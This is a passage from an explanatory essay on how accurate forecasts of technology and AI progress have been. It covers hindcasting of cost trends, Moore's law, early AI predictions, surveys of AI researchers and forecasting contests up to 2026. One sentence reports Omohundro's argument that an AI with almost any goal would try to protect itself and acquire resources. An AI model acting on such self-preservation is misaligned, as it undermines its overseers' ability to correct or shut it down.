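Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much those other limits matter. It is one way to reconcile the 12-fold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with METR's estimate that progress had only doubled. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is almost exactly 2. If this explanation is right, even infinitely fast AI on the same tasks would raise the speed-up only to about 2.2. For a much larger speed-up, AI would have to take over more of the remaining 45%.

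The histories of driving and radiology are weak evidence against the reply, because AI could do very little research for most of the period they cover. They are more useful for showing which bottlenecks AI might remove. For example, better software can help a car handle an unfamiliar junction, but the car would still need a permit.

Spending more money can shorten some delays that look fixed. It would take 100 cars 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles, but 2,500 cars could do it in six months, provided the developer doesn't change the software so much that the earlier miles no longer count. Other delays stay the same however much is spent. Martino pointed out in his radio interview that a baby takes nine months however many people work on it. Similarly, if a medical trial has to follow its patients for five years, AI might choose a better drug to test or find enough patients in a week,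 but the results would still take five years unless regulators agreed to accept earlier evidence.

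## How accurate forecasts about computing and other technologies have been

People remember the forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists because they missed so badly, so they are a poor guide to how wrong forecasts usually are. Researchers measure the typical error by applying one forecasting rule to many technologies and counting every result. They use a method called hindcasting, in which they forecast later years using only the data up to some past year, then compare the forecasts with what happened.

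### The normal size of an error

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and milk. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage pushes the cost above the trend this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

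A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m years and extends it from the latest price. The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks keep arriving, and the estimated drift is slightly off, which matters more the further it is extended. After τ years, the variance of the error is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data. In longer forecasts, the error in estimating the drift adds more to the forecast error than the new shocks do.

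Suppose K is 0.2 in natural logarithms, so that a typical shock raises the cost by about 22% or lowers it by 18%. For a ten-year forecast based on five years of data, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 20) = 1.2. Its square root is 1.1, and e^1.1 is about 3, so the true cost should end up within a factor of 3 of the forecast about two times in three. With 20 years of data, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 5) = 0.6, and the factor falls to 2.2.

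Those figures assume that shocks in different years are independent. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as this assumption predicted. They therefore let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year's change, a share they chose to match the errors.

| Years of past data | Typical error after ten years, independent shocks | Typical error after ten years, correlated shocks |
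|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 3.0 | factor of 4.2 |
| 20 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |
| Unlimited | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.3 |

With that correction, the model described more than 6,000 hindcasts well at every forecast horizon up to 20 years. Longer records gave better forecasts, so the older data were still useful. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest horizons, but few technologies had records long enough to test this.

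Forecasters' real errors were probably somewhat larger than those Farmer and Lafond found, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no clear improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which technologies to drop after seeing each one's whole record, which someone forecasting the price of nuclear power in its early years could not have done.

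### Errors in price and errors in date

Technologies that improve quickly also have larger price shocks, so their future prices are harder to predict. But AI forecasters mostly want to know when a technology will reach a threshold, and that date can be easier to predict for fast-improving technologies. Dividing the error in the logarithm of the price by the yearly drift gives the error in years. The next table does this for a threshold ten years away, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates, 20 years of data and correlated shocks.

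| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Typical error in price | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | factor of 3.5 | 2.5 years |
| Hard disks | 44% | factor of 5.3 | 2.9 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | factor of 7.2 | 4.4 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | factor of 2.2 | 7.8 years |

A forecast of transistor prices could be wrong by a factor of 3.5 and still be only two and a half years off, because the price falls that far in that time. Solar panel prices fall more slowly, so a much smaller error in forecasting them would put the date off by almost eight years.

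### What a short record means for AI

AI indicators improve even faster than transistors, but their records are short. METR's time horizon goes back only to 2019, and the faster recent trend covers about three years. Testing more models from the same years only reduces measurement error. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values in the record, so 30 models released over three years still provide only three years of evidence.

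Farmer and Lafond's results also allow a rough check on the forecast that Kwa and colleagues made in March 2025, which was that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Farmer and Lafond fitted two formulas for how shocks grow with the rate of improvement. For a seven-month doubling time and six years of data, these formulas give intervals roughly three and a half to five and a half years wide, even if the shocks are independent. Their data are on costs, though, and the length of tasks that AI can complete is not a cost and has grown faster than anything they studied. The calculation therefore shows only that two years was probably much too narrow, as Kwa and colleagues had warned.

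By November 2026, the seven-month trend would have reached about seven hours, but METR measured 27 hours. The trend was off by a factor of 3.7 after 20 months, which by the same calculation is only 1 to 1.6 times the typical error. Progress may well have sped up for a lasting reason, but an error of this size is not strong evidence that it did.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

Extending a trend over time leaves out the cause of the improvement. Wright's law tries to supply one. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled, presumably because manufacturers learned from experience. In symbols:

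cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

For solar panels, b is about 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−0.38), or 23%.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law with hindcasts on 51 technologies. The hindcasts assumed that future production was known, an advantage no real forecaster has, but Wright's law still did only slightly better than extending the cost trend over time. The two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

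The reason is that production tends to grow exponentially. The cumulative production of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years, and a 23% fall every 2.2 years equals a fall of about 11% a year, which matches the trend over time. A boom or slump in one year's sales barely changes this, because it affects only a small part of the total ever produced. The technologies in the study came from published examples of Wright's law, which probably favoured that law.

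The two methods give different forecasts only if production starts growing at a different rate, for example because a government orders far more solar panels. Wright's law then predicts that costs will fall faster, but this assumes that production causes the fall. The data can't establish that, because cheaper panels also sell better.

AI forecasters face the same problem when they extrapolate capability from training compute instead of time. As long as compute grows steadily, both methods predict about the same date, so their agreement adds little evidence. The predictions would differ if spending on compute suddenly slowed.

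### Reviews of long-range forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before 2000. A panel of experts later scored the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true by 2000, but about 80% of those in computers and communication had. No other field did better than about 50%. The panel gave some of its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of its worst to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

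Albright's explanation is that computing already had sustained trends in 1967, with capabilities rising and costs falling, while most other fields had nothing comparable to extend. This fits the small date errors in the transistor forecasts. The chip industry may also have helped make its own forecast come true. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, companies came to believe they had to match the expected pace or fall behind their competitors. But some of the computing forecasts may have been easier, since large companies were already buying computers in 1967, while human hibernation was not in use.

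Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident, since the panel accepted only about 45%. They may have meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance of happening, but he thinks this less likely because they gave odds as high as 83% for innovations on a separate "less likely" list.

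In a broader review, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Those based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. Events were about equally likely to come earlier or later than forecast, so forecasters can't correct the average error by always adding a few years.

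The difference in accuracy between methods is uncertain. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so their success rate may reflect the quality of that report rather than the method. The trend forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% to 68%.

Mullins also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as those for ten years ahead (36% and 34%). However, these percentages make the distant forecasts look more accurate in years than they were, because a forecast usually counted as a success if the event came within 30% of the predicted wait. That allows an error of three years in a ten-year forecast and nine years in a 30-year one.

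Many old forecasts can't be scored. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asked how far a grant-maker should trust predictions ten or more years ahead, and found that he could learn very little from the historical record. Often the wording is too vague. In 1964, experts predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but the data needed to score a precise forecast can be missing. A forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over was hard to score because a main source counted from age 15.

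The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but very overconfident if they claimed 90%. Usually nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have predicted at the time, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Mullins reports that every method beat uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since in most cases nobody planned to check their predictions.

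Hindcasts of costs avoid most of these problems because the forecasting rule is fixed and the outcome is a number. But they can't test predictions about what events a given cost will lead to, and forecasts seem to get worse at that step. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts in the relevant field did no better than other people.

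### Predicting the end of Moore's law

Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho studied forecasts about computers published up to 1964. According to the summary in IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, the forecasts were too pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic for most of the 1950s and realistic from 1958.

Gordon Moore's forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In 1965 he predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975, about twice the 32,000 he later counted for the most complex chip on sale. That chip was an unusual kind of memory. An article from the Electrochemical Society describes it as well out of the mainstream and puts the actual doubling time for the decade at 17 months instead of 12, a 130-fold rise instead of a thousandfold one.

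In 1975 Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years, but only after about five more years at the old pace. His calculation had pointed to an immediate slowdown, but he overrode it because he knew Intel was developing larger memory chips, as he explains in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law* (Moore, 1995). Those chips turned out to be prone to random errors and never went on sale as memories, and the pace slowed immediately.

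Meanwhile, other experts were predicting that progress would stop. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a mask, and Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, describes how the industry had confidently expected this method to reach its limit since 1977. The prediction came from a formula in optics:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the optics and the light-sensitive coating. Experts assumed that k was 1, the shortest usable wavelength was 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and the largest practical aperture was about 0.167. That gives a limit of 1.4 microns.

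The formula was correct, but the values for k and the aperture reflected the equipment and habits of the time. Lens makers went on to produce much larger apertures than anyone had thought possible. Better coatings and more skilled users brought k down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. Chipmakers also learned to work with a smaller margin for focusing errors, which had been the main argument against larger lenses. By 1994 experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns, seven times smaller than the old one. Since the number of components that fit on a chip rises with the square of this improvement, the old limit implied a component count that was too low by a factor of 49, or more than five and a half doublings. The mistake was also expensive, as IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray printing, one of the methods that were expected to take over.

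Henderson reports that in 1994 experts again expected a replacement for optical printing within three to four years. A year later Moore doubted that conventional optics could go below 0.18 microns, though he admitted that he and others in the industry had said the same about one micron. Manufacturers went on to print features well below 0.1 microns with ultraviolet light. According to Physics World, Moore later told an interviewer that he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead before some kind of wall, but that "those walls keep receding".

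G. Dan Hutcheson, a chip industry analyst, claims in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* to have been right all 38 times he bet that Moore's law would continue. These were bets on nearly the same question, so they are not 38 independent successes. The pessimists were also partly right eventually, since chip designers say progress has been slower than Moore's law since about 2010, according to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*. However, someone who had predicted the end every year since 1977 would have been wrong for more than 30 years before that.

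Some predicted limits have arrived on time, as when clock speeds stopped rising. When someone claims that an AI trend will soon stall, it helps to check which numbers in the argument come from physics and which only describe current practice.

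## The record of confident forecasts about AI

Experts who misjudged the limits of chip printing had a formula whose numbers others could check, but the first people to predict human-level AI had no trend to extend and relied on judgement. Some expected it within 20 years, while critics doubted that digital computers could ever be intelligent. Later forecasters had benchmarks, so their errors are easier to measure.

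### Early optimism

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". Ten people would spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. The organisers thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer.

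Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh write in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that predictions as plausible as those in the Dartmouth proposal have rarely turned out so wrong. The organisers were the best experts available and had divided the problem into sensible parts. Computers could already do calculations that few people could manage, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding English would be harder. This judgment is a little harsh, since the proposal promised an advance on one or more problems, not a solution to all of them. But every task on the list took decades longer than the organisers seem to have expected.

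The field's pioneers made bolder statements over the next 15 years. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources for Open Philanthropy.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" within ten years | 1967 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will become "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
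| 1961 | Marvin Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Intelligent machines will set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Within a generation, "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | 1990s |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine will far surpass any person's intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

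IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 40 years after Simon predicted it would take ten. Over eight years, Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, moved his central date from 1978 to about 1994, a delay of about two years for every year that passed.

Muehlhauser still thinks people exaggerate how extreme the early predictions were. Simon's 1960 sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected them to keep manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services, which fairly describes what was still hard for machines decades later. This context makes the economic claim less extreme, but the technical claim was plainly wrong by 1980.

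The most extreme quotation, which may be invented, comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Darrach also called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a robot as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

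The best evidence on what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Optimists like Simon were a minority even near the peak of the hype, which Muehlhauser places between 1956 and 1973. After 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. A second boom in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task, some of which saved companies money.

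### Claims about what computers could not do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He predicted that their early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties because human language is ambiguous, people rely on context, and much of object recognition is unconscious. Armstrong and colleagues consider his analysis astonishingly perceptive for someone with no background in computing.

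Dreyfus was wrong to treat these difficulties as a limit. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers, and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines with them. Digital computers later did everything he had singled out as an obstacle, mostly with methods that did not exist in 1965. Readers at the time had good reasons to trust the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, but doing so would have left them worse informed about the next 20 years.

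John Searle's *Chinese room* argument of 1980 has a similar record. Searle imagined following written instructions to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The argument sets no limit on what a program can do. However, Armstrong and colleagues draw from it the testable claim that AI built from hand-written symbols and rules would fail because its designers mistook labels for understanding. Researchers did largely abandon that approach, but they replaced it with other programs on digital computers, which Searle's argument covers equally.

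Confident forecasts of slow AI progress lasted well into the era of language models. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had long thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. In 2023, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, he said the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard.

### Attempts to score old predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample of AI forecasts, so Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. In a 2012 paper, they examined the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Many people cited this as proof that AI researchers have no special insight into when AI will arrive.

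The finding rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread the column for predictions based on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert opinion, as a list of experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, appeared among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

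Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what people actually did. The groups now looked different:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The table doesn't show that any group was more accurate. People who believe general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, so the first group may have been optimistic before they became experts. Muehlhauser adds that the collection is not very diverse. About 70% of the forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

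Kurzweil's predictions are easier to judge because he made so many. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which extrapolates from the falling price of computation, describes the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues split the description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess as many as they could, in random order. Of 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. The volunteers allowed Kurzweil two extra years, and one of them supplied almost a third of the assessments.

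Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 as correct, or 94%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's trend deserves more attention than his judgement of how well he has used it. Their last case is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an AI with almost any goal would try to protect itself and gather resources, which gives no date to check. They think it works better as a warning of what could happen than as a prediction of what must happen.

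### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are when the respondents' combined answers give a 50% chance of this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey, which Grace's group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

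| Survey | Respondents | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which surveyed researchers expected human-level AI moved 19 years earlier. It would have moved eight years later if human-level AI were always about 30 years away, as people joke. But the researchers don't seem to have a firm view. When Grace's group asked them in 2024 when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, they answered 2098. Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

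Nobody can score these dates yet, but respondents also predicted smaller milestones. In 2023, Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 group did well, with dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. Planned Obsolescence points out that, among the misses, robots and game-playing programs progressed more slowly than the researchers had expected, while language and programming progressed faster.

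The 2022 group's forecasts looked much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than predicted and none arrived late. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out, including an AI that could beat poker champions, which the researchers expected in 2027. Within months, ChatGPT reached five more that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

The "nine to none" result is less damning than it sounds, because the earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024 and Alexander graded the answers in 2023, before any milestone could be late. If unbiased forecasters date 100 milestones to 2032, half will arrive before then and half after. By 2027 perhaps 20 will have arrived, all of them early, and counting only those 20 would make the forecasters look far too cautious. Stronger evidence against the 2022 group is that eight of the nine milestones arrived at dates to which it had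 given less than a 10% chance. But five of those eight came from ChatGPT, so the eight are closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

### Contests and panels since 2021

Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed day avoid this problem, since they can turn out too high or too low. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the best model had scored about 7% in early 2021. The forecasters expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

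Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the forecasters did. A year later he made new forecasts for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his predicted range.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across three language model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025.

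The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So a habit of expecting slow change can't by itself explain their errors about AI.

Results are more mixed when the questions cover more than benchmarks. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 that had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware, the number of research papers, and perhaps some economic measures. These errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. Prieto doubts that every question was relevant to AI progress. The hardware questions, for instance, included a ranking of supercomputers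 that mostly run scientific simulations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected regular forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. One early question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

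The panel knew about such misses, but its next forecasts still underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May 2026, three days before the spring survey closed, METR estimated the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. That was already close to the 3.4 hours the median expert expected for the end of the year.

### Mathematics in 2026

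The largest errors were in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He was on the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He predicted then that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

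FrontierMath problems have known answers, but in December 2024 Grace's group also asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

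The LEAP panel came closer than the researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but if the experts assumed the same chance each year until it happened, 60% over 15 years implies only about 6% in the first year. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such results in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

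Armstrong and colleagues had warned in 2014 that the timing of this kind of achievement is hard to predict. They distinguished grind, where more work reliably brings the goal closer, from insight, which requires an unexpected idea. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The distinction may matter less when a company can set thousands of AI agents to look for the idea, because the search then becomes a kind of grind.

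### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Some forecasters predicted benchmark scores accurately. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI, predicted the year-end values of several indicators. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic than most researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems.

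The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They expected a top score of 88%, but the best model reached 80.9%. Faulty tests in the benchmark may be part of the reason, though Epoch AI thought they were too rare to explain the gap.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, was also too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%. An event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen in May 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or in December 2027 at 75%.

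Individual measures differed widely from the average. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario, but its market value was months behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's report on Anthropic as showing that AI was speeding up research there by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

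Forecasts about the wider economy have held up best. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds none. This was easier to forecast than FrontierMath, because someone who knew nothing about AI would also have expected GDP to carry on roughly as before. Harder forecasts have yet to be tested. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a survey in which economists, superforecasters and others expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over five years.

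### Why the errors differ by field

The table compares some of the clearest cases. The forecasts for the end of 2025 come from the survey of 421 people.

| Field | Forecast | Result | Progress compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 13% in June 2022 | 50% | Much faster |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57% in June 2022 | 68% | Faster |
| Research mathematics | Famous open problem solved about 2054 | Solved in 2026 | 28 years earlier |
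| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% at end of 2025 | 82% | Faster |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% at end of 2025 | 72.6% | Faster |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% at end of 2025 | 80.9% | Slower |
| Household robots | Fold laundry as well as the best people by 2021 or 2022 | Not by 2023 | Slower |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion a year at end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Almost twice as high |
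| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% at end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Slower |

In mathematics, the trend available to forecasters was misleading. When researchers introduced the MATH benchmark, they reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better methods. Those methods appeared within 18 months. Todd made a similar mistake in 2025. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one.

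He also blames the percentage scale. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores hide how fast a model is improving. The S-shaped curve behind capability indices corrects for this by using the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

On this scale, FrontierMath's rise from 2% to 40% during 2025 is a move from −3.9 to −0.4. Nine more months at the same pace would bring it to 2.2, or a score of 90%, close to the actual 94%. A straight line in percentage points would have given 69%. Even on this scale, the forecast depends on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score to 24% by the time many people answered the survey, and starting from 24% instead of 2% lowers the forecast for September 2026 to 54%.

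Many revenue forecasts were too low because respondents extended growth of two to three times a year, while the three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold. Robotics, by contrast, lacked plentiful data to learn from, and practice was slow. Researchers in both 2016 and 2022 expected the video game *Angry Birds* to be among the first milestones AI would reach, but it still hadn't been reached in 2023, perhaps because nobody with a large budget cared enough to try. Respondents may have judged how hard a task was, when the date also depended on whether a developer wanted to solve it.

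### Should forecasters expect faster progress?

Todd concludes that almost everyone except AI company leaders expected too little from AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small anonymous website, seems to show the opposite, but it had settled only five predictions by September, too few to prove much. Only one had come true, and the failures included Hinton's remark about radiologists and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site logs its own selection of the loudest public predictions, and these tend to be extreme, so a low success rate is no surprise.

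Todd's evidence has its own bias, because most of it comes from benchmarks, whose creators tend to pick tasks that models might soon manage. Low starting scores also leave more room to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. A forecast of 13% can be at most 13 points too high but up to 87 points too low.

The timing of a review also matters. Todd wrote in October 2026, when some forecasts for the end of the year had already proved too low. Forecasts that might be too high, such as his own prediction that revenue from leading AI companies would reach $225 billion, could not yet be judged.

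Scorers also have to interpret the predictions. The Ledger counts Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar prediction in their own scenario, that AIs would work more like employees in 2025, to be fairly accurate. Their figure of 65% also depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 65% of the scenario's pace, averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. Unlike Kurzweil, they disclosed all three figures and chose the least flattering.

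It can even be unclear what a forecast means. LEAP's experts predicted what share of the panel would later say that rapid AI progress best described the world. The result was 23%, which LEAP's first report gave as the experts' chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who thought rapid progress impossible, and expected a quarter of the panel to disagree, would have answered 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now makes the distinction clear, after criticism from the blogger titotal and others.

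Selection doesn't explain all of the misses. Forecasters predicted scores on MATH, MMLU, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro for specific dates, and different groups missed in the same direction over five years. This is good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers. It is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because many of them trace back to two surprises, the language models of 2022 and the reasoning models of 2024.

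A general rule to expect faster progress would have produced poor forecasts for household robots and SWE-bench Verified, and very poor ones in 1960. It could also mean correcting for an error that forecasters have already fixed. Steinhardt's second forecast and the 421 forecasters' median for FrontierMath would have been less accurate if they had been more aggressive.

A forecaster can make a more specific correction by starting from the recent trend in the relevant field and departing from it only with a reason. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat an algorithm that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the algorithm had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

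## Averaging separate forecasts

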